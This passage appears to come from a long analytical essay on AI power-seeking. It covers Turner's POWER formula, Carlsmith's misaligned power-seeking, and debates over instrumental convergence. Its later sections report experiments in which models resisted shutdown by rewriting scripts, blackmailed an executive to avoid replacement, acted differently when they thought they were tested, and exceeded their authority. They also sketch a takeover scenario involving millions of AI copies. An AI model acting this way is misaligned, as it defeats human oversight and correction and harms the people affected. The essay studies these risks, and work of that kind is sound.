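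POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

- s is the state the agent is in now.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how patient the agent is. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its full value.
- V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect, starting from s, if it always made the best choices for its reward function.
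- R(s) is the reward for the present state. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and has no control over it.
- E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how probable each one is.
- (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a kind of average reward per step. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this back into 1.

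Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with n doors. Each door leads to a different room, and the robot can never leave the room it enters. The reward for each room is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The robot knows the rewards and picks the best room, whose reward we can call M. It then receives M at every step for ever, so

V\*(s, γ) − R(s) = γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM/(1 − γ).

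Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M, so the robot's POWER is the average value of M. The chance that all n rewards are below some number x is xⁿ, which gives

E[M] = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

The robot's POWER is 1/2 with one door, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Each extra door adds less than the one before, and it takes 99 doors to reach 0.99. A robot that is permanently shut down has the same POWER as a robot with one door.

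Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's motives. A robot that walks into a hallway with three doors instead of a hallway with two counts as seeking power, even if it did so only because the other hallway was dark.

An agent may do better by choosing less POWER. In one example, one route gives access to three end states and has a POWER of 3/4, while another gives access to only two of them and has a POWER of 2/3. The second route is the best choice for two thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour unless the agent wants the third end state.

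The formula assumes that the agent always makes the best choices. This can give odd results, such as implying that you have the power to win the lottery because you could choose the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant based on the best plan the agent knows. They apply it to an environment with five end states. If rewards are uniform, as in the hallway, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Learning alone raises this to 3/4 once the agent knows how to reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five.

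POWER also depends on how patient the agent is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if every state can eventually reach every other, then all states have the same POWER when γ equals 1. A perfectly patient agent loses nothing by having few resources now if it can always gain more later. For very patient agents, the main changes in POWER come from steps they can't reverse, such as permanent shutdown.

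A more serious problem is that POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible reward function gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, being shut down has the highest POWER. Oberman objects that a measure of power should reflect how well an agent can steer outcomes, not how lucky it is. In the hallway example, a robot locked in a room that is certain to give a reward of 1 has a POWER of 1. That is higher than the POWER of 3/4 for a robot with three doors, even though the locked robot has no choices left.

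One alternative is to compare the options themselves. Oberman treats one situation as at least as powerful as another if it allows the agent to bring about every future that the other allows. This avoids assumptions about rewards, but it leaves many situations unranked. For example, a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel freely each have options that the other lacks. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead measures each person's power as a single number, in bits, based on how likely they are to reach each of many possible goals.

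Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can reliably predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. His proof applies whenever there are three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four, and an agent can either rule out one and have a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should rule it out, since it is then certain to get something it likes, instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise the chance of that outcome, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. We can't say which option an agent would find more empowering without knowing something about its goals.

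### Misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith's forecast concerns misaligned power-seeking, which is narrower than POWER-seeking. Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts by an AI system, caused by problems with its objectives, to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. The table applies each part of this definition to four cases.

| Case | Does it seek power? | Is this unintended? | Are its objectives the problem? |
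|---|---|---|---|
| Grid AI that supplies only one of two towns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trading AI that misjudges a share price | Only the profits it was built to seek | The loss is | No |
| Police robot that pins down the wrong person but still obeys orders | Yes, over one person | Yes | Depends on why it did so |
| AI that grabs power as its developer expected | Yes | Yes, according to Carlsmith | Yes |

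In the trading case, the AI wrongly believes that the price will rise. Given that belief, its designers would prefer it to try to lose money, so in that sense it is trying to do something they don't want. Carlsmith thinks we should handle this by interpreting the objective and the system's abilities together in a common-sense way, but admits that a perfect definition is hard to find.

Carlsmith uses the police robot, an example from Garfinkel, to show that misaligned power-seeking need not be very worrying as an existential risk, since the robot still follows human instructions. But a witness could not tell whether the robot's camera had simply confused two faces, a mistake like the trading AI's, or the robot had learned to value arrests regardless of guilt, which would be a problem with its objectives.

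Researchers who test real systems also have difficulty telling power-seeking from error. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven language models a total of 2,800 tasks running a simulated computer system. They defined power-seeking as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers considered 11 of these harmless, leaving 40, or about 1.4 per cent of the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but the researchers attributed some of its behaviour to hallucination. It treated a list of later tasks as permission to start them and guessed what the instructions would be, which is closer to a mistake than to an attempt to expand its own authority.

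The count also depends on what the researchers left out. They sent some models a security alert, with the correct code, telling them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts on the grounds that someone was trying to trick it. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately as resistance to goal modification and excluded it from the power-seeking scores, although their definition includes evading oversight. Opus's score was about 1 per cent after correction, and including these refusals would have made it far higher. But if the model really believed the alerts were fake, its refusals were mistakes, not misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the rates are now of limited use.

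### Full and practical PS-alignment

A system might never seek power and still be disposed to seize it in a situation that never comes up. Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned (PS stands for "power-seeking") if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking in response to any physically possible input. It is practically PS-aligned if it would not do so in response to any input it will actually receive. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, so directly rewriting a neural network's internal values does not count. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier, who can be loyal even if arbitrary brain surgery could make them disloyal.

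Suppose the grid AI would break into outside computers only during a storm bad enough to cut off both towns, and no such storm ever comes. The AI is practically PS-aligned but not fully PS-aligned. An identical system in a stormier country might not even be practically PS-aligned. Carlsmith says that practical PS-alignment is what ultimately matters, but he would consider it a red flag if there were any circumstances in which a system would seize power from its developers. A developer who relies on practical PS-alignment has to predict or control everything the system will encounter.

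A fully PS-aligned system can still do harm. The grid AI might plan to favour one town for years without ever considering a plan that involved gaining more power. Alignment with a designer also doesn't make a system good for anyone else. If someone who cares only about making paperclips builds a machine whose only goal is the same, the machine is fully aligned with its designer.

### Where "unintended" gives no clear answer

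Designers can intend a result without foreseeing how a system will achieve it. DeepMind's designers, for example, intended AlphaGo to play well but did not foresee every move it would make. Carlsmith leaves "intended" vague and assumes that behaviour such as lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting shutdown by the appropriate people is generally unintended.

This works for ordinary cases, but not for a developer who thinks her system will probably grab power, doesn't want it to, and deploys it anyway, perhaps because a rival is about to release something similar. Carlsmith counts the power grab as unintended, though not unforeseen, and concedes that this choice "isn't particularly principled". Designers may also have no intentions about situations they never considered, such as how their robot should react to an asteroid strike.

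Other words also have problems. "Unwanted" would fit the asteroid example better, but it would also cover being bad at games or at picking shares, which designers don't want either. "Catastrophic" would include disasters that have nothing to do with power and exclude small power grabs that are dangerous only in combination. Azarm and colleagues ask what a task requires instead of asking about intentions, but they acknowledge that the answer is often unclear to both the judges and the models.

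The choice can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone wanting them to. She divides this into a 6 per cent chance that the developers are taken by surprise and a 4 per cent chance that they thought it likely and went ahead anyway. Her forecast is 10 per cent if she follows Carlsmith, but 6 per cent if she thinks knowingly running such a risk amounts to intending the result, even though she expects the same events in both cases.

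Under the stricter reading, the estimated risk could also fall because the danger had become more obvious. As evidence of danger builds up, more developers will foresee what their systems might do, so the forecast will exclude more of the possible disasters. Carlsmith's reading avoids this problem, but it still excludes cases where a government builds an AI to seize power on its behalf and the AI does exactly what the government intended.

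## How much power such systems would be expected to seek

APS systems could recognise the advantages of power. A forecast of takeover also depends on how many of them would act on this, and how far they would go. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk and call this one the Problem of Power-Seeking. In outline, it has four steps:

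1. People will deploy some APS systems with objectives their designers did not intend.
2. Power would help with most objectives of this kind.
3. The systems can see that it would help, so they will try to gain it.
4. Some will try to gain so much that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

The last three steps rely on instrumental convergence. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are often called by that name. The table pairs each with a similar claim about people and money.

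| Claim | What it means for power | A similar claim about money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve | Most people could do more of what they want if they were richer |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power | Most people work for pay |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would probably pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded | Most people would take all the money in the world if they could |

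Bostrom's original statement of the thesis asserts the first claim and infers the second from it. But people often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives another reason. Being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

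The risk argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit or something close to it, because an AI can pursue power without threatening anyone's future, for example by opening an unauthorised trading account. However, the third claim may be slightly stronger than necessary. If one system could take over alone, even a rare case would be enough. Carlsmith also counts power-seeking in aggregate, which would include thousands of systems that might push people out of power through small grabs, even if none of them sought control of the world. That route requires only Goal Pursuit, but anyone arguing for it would have to explain why people failed to reverse the grabs as they happened.

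Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states. A state may want power without obliterating its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related criticism that convergence scenarios usually involve an agent with one overriding goal, whereas intelligence may depend on having many. Both points weaken the step from the second claim to the third. But states also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, so their restraint is poor evidence of how an agent that nobody could punish would behave.

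### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith hypothesises that, in general and by default, APS systems will not be fully PS-aligned if they are not fully aligned and their misaligned behaviour includes strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives. This is a modest conclusion, because an AI isn't fully PS-aligned even if all it would ever take is an extra hour of computing time during one freak storm.

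One objection is that most people, like Garfinkel's couch potato, don't seem especially hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is for them to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI with much greater abilities might find many kinds of power as easy to get as that cheque.

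The cheque example is good evidence for Goal Pursuit but weaker evidence for the catastrophic version, because crossing the street for it harms nobody. If the cheque belonged to a hospital, many people would hand it in. Gallow adds that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that a superintelligence could gain power at little cost already assumes something about its desires. Greater ability may reduce the time and effort needed to rob the hospital, but it doesn't by itself make an agent mind the robbery less.

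Another objection is that evolution made humans seek power, and AI systems will not share that history. Carlsmith replies that his argument relies on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with humans. He takes more seriously the possibility that engineers, unlike evolution, could deliberately train the tendency away. Training might teach a system to ignore plans that involve gaining power, but the system would have to keep overlooking something it understood and that would help it, which strikes him as "a delicate dance". Garfinkel suggested that people do something similar, since they hardly ever consider murder. Carlsmith answers that murder rarely serves people's objectives, so they lose little by never thinking about it.

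### Is the claim true by definition?

Carlsmith describes instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, and he can imagine an APS system with problematic objectives that never seeks power. But he says he tried to define planning and awareness so that, roughly, we should expect a system to seek power by default if it is planning towards a problematic objective, power would promote that objective, and the system's models enable it to see this.

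The more firmly the definitions include this prediction, the less it can turn out to be false. A system that ignored an obvious and useful route to power would not count as planning in the required sense. It would then be uncertain whether real systems meet the definitions.

Suppose researchers offer ten AI systems a chance to gain power that would clearly help with their objectives. All ten can make plans and answer questions about power, but only six take the chance. On a loose reading of the definitions, all ten are APS systems and 60 per cent of them seek power. On a strict reading, only six are APS systems and all of them seek power. Either way, the forecaster should conclude that 60 per cent of the systems seek power:

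100% × 60% = 60% × 100% = 60%.

It is a mistake to use the loose reading to count how many systems qualify and the strict one to estimate how they behave. Doing so gives 100% × 100%, which wrongly counts the four harmless systems as dangerous. Carlsmith warns against this kind of slip between weaker and stronger concepts.

Even the strict reading leaves open whether power would promote the system's objectives once the system has counted the costs. This is a factual question that no definition of planning can answer. The grid AI that favours one town, for example, might score any plan involving unauthorised power so low that breaking into other computers would not serve its objectives.

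Definitions of power can also make results nearly trivial. Gallow notes that power, defined as the ability to pursue your ends without cost, is obviously useful, but so are cost-free birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard those. Tarsney replies that nearly trivial results can still be informative. An agent that would benefit from more power will usually accept some risk to get it, and we can ask how much risk it would accept.

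### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the claim. They proved that, in many environments, "most" reward functions make it best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Their unusual definition of "most" relies on shuffling a reward function, which means assigning the same rewards to different states. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

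Suppose a very patient robot can stay forever in room A or room B, or shut down permanently. The three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the robot should stay on in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in 1% of the possible orders.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose one action leads to a small set of options and another leads to a larger set containing a matching copy of the small one. Whenever a reward function favours the small set, swapping its rewards with those of the matching copy gives a function that favours the larger set. So at most half of the shuffles of the rewards favour the small set.

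The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score. Keeping options open can be harmless or even benefit people. For example, a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to smash it straight away, because smashing it removes options.

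The theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, and an agent that always makes the best choices. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them, which is much closer to a takeover than anything they proved.

### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting. The theorems are about shutdown, but an agent can resist shutdown without wanting to rule anyone. The result would help explain, later in the argument, why people couldn't simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to do so.

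A defender can fairly reply that resisting shutdown is a way of keeping power, and that it removes the most obvious check on everything else the system does. But a system could avoid being switched off in many ways, such as making backup copies or persuading the engineers to wait, and most of them fall well short of disempowering humanity.

Next, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can wander through but never leave, such as states in which it counts sheep in slightly different ways. If the robot with two rooms has 98 such states instead of a single shutdown state, the highest of its 100 rewards will fall in Dreamland in 98 per cent of shuffles. By the reasoning of the theorem, most agents would go there. Either engineers can easily make dangerous agents harmless by adding a Dreamland, or a clever agent would see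 that its states are nearly the same, and counting states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

The best reply compares positions without counting outcomes. Tarsney considers cases in which one position lets an agent do everything another allows and more. No agent could do worse in the first position, and some would do better, however finely we divide up the outcomes. Extra sheep don't change this, because Dreamland doesn't offer the outcomes available outside it. But real choices rarely meet this condition, because taking one path usually means giving something up.

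Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled rewards have no effect on what an agent wants. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values would have him harm her, because there are so many ways to do so. But he didn't end up with decent values merely by luck, and adding blackmail to the list of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that has learned from reasonable examples may be very unlikely to acquire most of the shuffled goals.

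One might respond that we know a lot about how people acquire their values but much less about what training does to an AI. Asking what agents with many different goals would do makes sense when we don't know an agent's goals, but we usually know something about them. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that some shuffles may be more likely than others. Their percentages therefore can't serve as probabilities in a forecast without further evidence about training.

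### Agents with random desires

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is seizing a power station. With more than two options or a series of decisions, he finds three biases in her choices.

If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In one example with three options, her chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. It isn't clear that this favours seeking power, since inventing new technology or fighting humanity could have very unpredictable results.

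Suppose that changing her desires would make Sia choose prize A over prize B later. She loses nothing by changing them if she prefers A now, but she does lose if she prefers B. So if we don't know what she desires, we should expect her to be more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Gallow shows that this bias towards keeping them remains in this example even if she also cares about the change itself.

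Suppose Sia sees one of ten prizes each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If we have no reason to expect her to want one prize more than another, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait in order to have more choices later.

The third bias, towards having more choices, looks most like power-seeking, but Gallow shows that it can favour risking death over certain survival. Suppose Sia can either choose certain survival, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. Every time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, a random Sia who sticks to her plans will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

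He also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are very unlikely.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject even the case for keeping one's goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. A commenter on their announcement of the paper replied that AI systems may care now whether their present goals succeed in future, roughly as people do. Such an agent would have a reason to protect its goals before anyone changed them. Whether AI systems will have such preferences depends partly on how developers train them.

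*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a different reply to Gallow. It argues that the human ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, and derives this from premises about the AI's persistence instead of a distribution of possible desires. But it concedes that the size of the effect remains an open question, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on that size.

### Tarsney's partial defence

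Tarsney defends the claim that power is useful by default, but he does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe. He also considers agents with unknown goals, and he distinguishes two cases by how reliably such agents would choose power. If one position offers all the options of another and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands the agent's options in every direction, so that it can do better whatever its goals are, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

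This seems to conflict with Gallow's result that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options, but the two analyses differ in what they let agents care about. Tarsney treats surviving and doing nothing as the same outcome as dying. Gallow lets Sia care about which action she took, so the two outcomes differ for her and she might prefer either. Gallow's example is an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi and would rather not stop to dismantle humanity.

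Both assumptions fit some systems. Someone who asks an AI to raise profits mostly cares about the result, and an AI trained only to raise profits might care about little else. But developers also train systems to avoid lying and to follow instructions, which may give them preferences about how they act. Tarsney acknowledges that a strong enough aversion to power could outweigh its usefulness. He suggests that an intrinsic dislike of power is no more likely than an intrinsic liking for it if we know nothing about an agent, but we usually know something about a trained system.

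His framework also helps to explain how far an agent might go. Suppose an agent rates outcomes from 0 to 1. It expects 0.6 if it carries on as it is and 0.9 if it gains more power, but the attempt has a probability p of failing and leaving it with 0. It should make the attempt if

(1 − p) × 0.9 > 0.6,

which means it will accept any risk of failure below one third. If the agent already expects 0.88, it should accept a risk of only about 2 per cent. An agent that is nearly satisfied has little reason to gamble, even though more power would still be useful to it.

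For this reason, Tarsney thinks the argument is most informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they want. Most agents would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it required great sacrifices. If AI systems instead share the world with many other agents, and even the strongest can't hope for such power, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what they will do. The case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore already includes an expectation about how concentrated power could become.

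Tarsney also responds to the point that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". He argues that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He is right about the stakes, but his theorems don't establish that probability for any real system. He says he has given no argument that the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random.

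### Would training produce goals that extreme?

If random goals are a poor model, the argument needs a reason to expect actual training to produce dangerous goals. Thorstad considers two ways this might happen. Designers may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent trained to reduce the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. An agent may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

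He accepts that such errors will happen but doubts they will be large enough for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which would require an AI to care far too little about human disempowerment or to value something else so much that it outweighed the harm. The examples mostly involve very simple systems, and he argues that language models understand human values much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

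Carlsmith had already argued that a capable AI will probably understand what people want, because understanding people is useful for many tasks. The hard part is getting it to pursue what they want for its own sake. A con artist, for example, may understand his victim's wishes very well without wanting to fulfill them. GPT-4o's answer is some evidence of good values, but a model can easily give the right answer in a conversation where nothing is at stake. A model's behavior as an agent, with a task to finish and an obstacle in the way, is better evidence.

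### Experiments on language models

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested whether models would resist being shut down. They gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The model could allow the shutdown or interfere, for instance by rewriting the shutdown script. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, the rate of interference varied greatly, and some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

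The models may have wanted to finish the problems and treated shutdown as an obstacle, as instrumental convergence predicts. They may also have misjudged which of two instructions mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind told models that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Or training may have rewarded models for getting past obstacles so often that they did it out of habit. The high rates of resistance under an explicit instruction make it harder to explain every model's behavior as simple confusion, but they don't show whether the models acted from habit or planning.

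*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models. In one scenario, a model managing email for an invented company learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't measure how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary work.

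The models might also have been playing along with an obvious story. To check this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of trials when it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it said it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognised the scenario as fiction. It also suggests that tests could make a model look safer than it is, although a model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour.

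These rates are far higher than the 1.4 per cent that Azarm and colleagues found in simulated system administration tasks. The difference is unsurprising because those tasks seldom made power-seeking the obvious way to succeed. It fits Carlsmith's point that power-seeking depends on circumstances as well as objectives. Developers have since replaced the models in the shutdown and blackmail experiments too.

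AI agents have also misbehaved outside staged experiments. OpenAI disclosed a number of incidents in 2026 in which its own agents exceeded their authority, Fortune reported that October. These cases matter because nobody designed them to tempt the agent. But an agent may overstep because it is too persistent or misreads its instructions, rather than because it seeks power. The rate of such incidents also can't be calculated without knowing how many runs were uneventful.

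This evidence bears mainly on Goal Pursuit. It shows that some language-model agents will take unauthorised steps to keep running or finish a task, at least in some situations. If these models count as APS systems and their objectives caused the behaviour, one such case is enough to show that a model isn't fully PS-aligned. The experiments add little to the case for Goal Realization, because it was already clear that a model can't solve more maths problems after it has shut down.

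Catastrophic Goal Pursuit remains almost untested. A model that rewrites a shutdown script to finish its sums has not shown that it would disempower humanity for the same purpose. One that allows the shutdown might still act differently if it stood to gain much more. A direct test would have to give a model a believable chance of controlling humanity, and Claude Opus 4's results suggest that its response might depend on whether it believed the chance was real.

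## Other ways to define the dangerous class of AI systems

Carlsmith deliberately made the class of APS systems wide enough to include some that might never threaten anyone. Other writers define the dangerous class by how many things a system can do, how much it changes the world, how much force many copies would have together, or whether it has both a motive and an opportunity to seize power.

### Breadth of ability

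Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A machine locked in a basement could outthink every living general and still have almost no military capacity, so it would meet Bostrom's definition and arguably fail the other. Including military capacity in the definition shifts some of the uncertainty from whether a superintelligence could defeat us to whether anybody will build one.

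The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is not well defined when we compare species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, cites a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and others that jokingly used the same reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on whether you compare length or weight, but a jumbo jet is larger on any sensible measure. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

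This defence of the word works well for machines that are far more capable than humans. It helps less near the boundary, where a forecaster has to decide whether a system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at running a shop belongs in the class.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are few real-world tasks at which AI could far outperform people, as it has in chess. In their view, people are already close to the limit of what is possible in forecasting political events, or in persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. Assuming that it does would be like concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles per hour because the fastest runner can't. Hackenburg and colleagues' later results on persuasion count against a general human ceiling. They don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction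 about persuasion, because giving money to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised the term in 2002. Goertzel wanted a book title and a name to distinguish the work from research on narrow AI. His loose definition required the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, along with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control". It therefore included something like agency, which many later definitions leave out.

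A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) lists what public figures seem to mean by AGI or by vaguer substitutes such as "powerful AI". For the journalists Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose, it is AI that can do almost any individual cognitive task as well as a human, though it might still be quite specialised. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI mean AI that can do work worthy of a Nobel Prize. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means a machine that thinks like a human in all respects, the AI researcher Yann LeCun means one that can operate in the physical world, and Elon Musk means one smarter than the smartest human. An AI that could do Nobel-level work but not household chores would be AGI by some of these definitions and not by others.

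Carlsmith says that people who contrast AGI with narrow AI often confuse the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. A system that could learn any office job in a month but hasn't yet learned any has, in one sense, more general intelligence than a system that already does a thousand jobs but can't learn another. Yet the second system is more useful to an employer or someone plotting harm. He adds that people sometimes use "AGI" to mean little more than "the big AI thing".

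Of the broad thresholds, Carlsmith prefers machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is easier to define, but small changes in wording still affect forecasts. In answers from 2017 that Carlsmith cites, the median expert gave a probability of more than 30 or more than 50 per cent, depending on how the question was put, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. For the full automation of labour by the same year, the figures were 3 and 10 per cent. People might keep some jobs that machines could do, because customers prefer a human or the law requires one, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Carlsmith calls the answers "notably inconsistent" and puts little weight on the exact numbers.

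The choice between these thresholds would matter less if AI passed them all within a short time. Bensinger and colleagues expect this, and point to the game of Go. Within about a year, AI went from never having beaten a human professional to never losing a match against the best. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that Go is a special case because a program can play itself millions of times at no risk to anyone. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns from experience and not a fixed limit on learning. If that is right, the gap between the thresholds could shrink as learning methods improve. For anyone who expects a gap of decades, it matters far more which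 threshold a forecast refers to.

### Effects on the world

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't depend on how the AI works or how many tasks it can do, which makes it convenient for economists and for anyone who wants to avoid arguments about intelligence.

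Carlsmith rejects it as a threshold for his purposes. AI that disempowered all of humanity would certainly count as transformative, but this is the very thing he wants to forecast: "it's the result, not the cause". Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI transforms the economy peacefully and a 10 per cent chance that AI takes over before it has transformed anything else. The chance of transformative AI is then 40 per cent, and the chance of takeover given transformative AI is

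10% ÷ 40% = 25%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the forecaster had to decide how likely a takeover was before she could arrive at the 40 per cent, so splitting the question in two has not made it any easier. If she later raises her estimate of takeover to 20 per cent, her estimate for transformative AI rises to 50 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about the economy.

One could avoid this by requiring a particular rate of economic growth instead. Carlsmith replies that disempowerment doesn't require such growth, because a few systems might seize power while the economy was growing at its usual pace.

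The philosopher Leonard Dung nearly defines the class by its effects. In *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI* (2024), he argues that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity, that people will build them, that some will be misaligned, and that the misaligned ones will try to disempower us because doing so is useful for many goals. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* groups Dung with Carlsmith among the writers who raise concerns about power-seeking, but Dung and Carlsmith have different systems in mind. A system that outperformed every human scientist would still fall outside Dung's class if it could not disempower us.

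Dung's definition is not circular, because a system can be capable of disempowering humanity without ever doing so. It also removes a step from the argument, since any system in the class that tries to disempower humanity has a real prospect of success. However, like the test that Garfinkel proposed to Carlsmith, the definition depends on the world around the system as well as the system itself, so most of the difficult questions arise in deciding which systems belong to the class.

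### Combined force

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that the danger doesn't require a single brilliant machine, which is what the definitions by breadth encourage people to picture. He imagines an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that a remote worker could do on a computer, but no better. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that if it arrived around 2036, its makers could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

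That is more than a hundred times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so their number might soon reach billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, which would worry most of us even if none of them was a genius.

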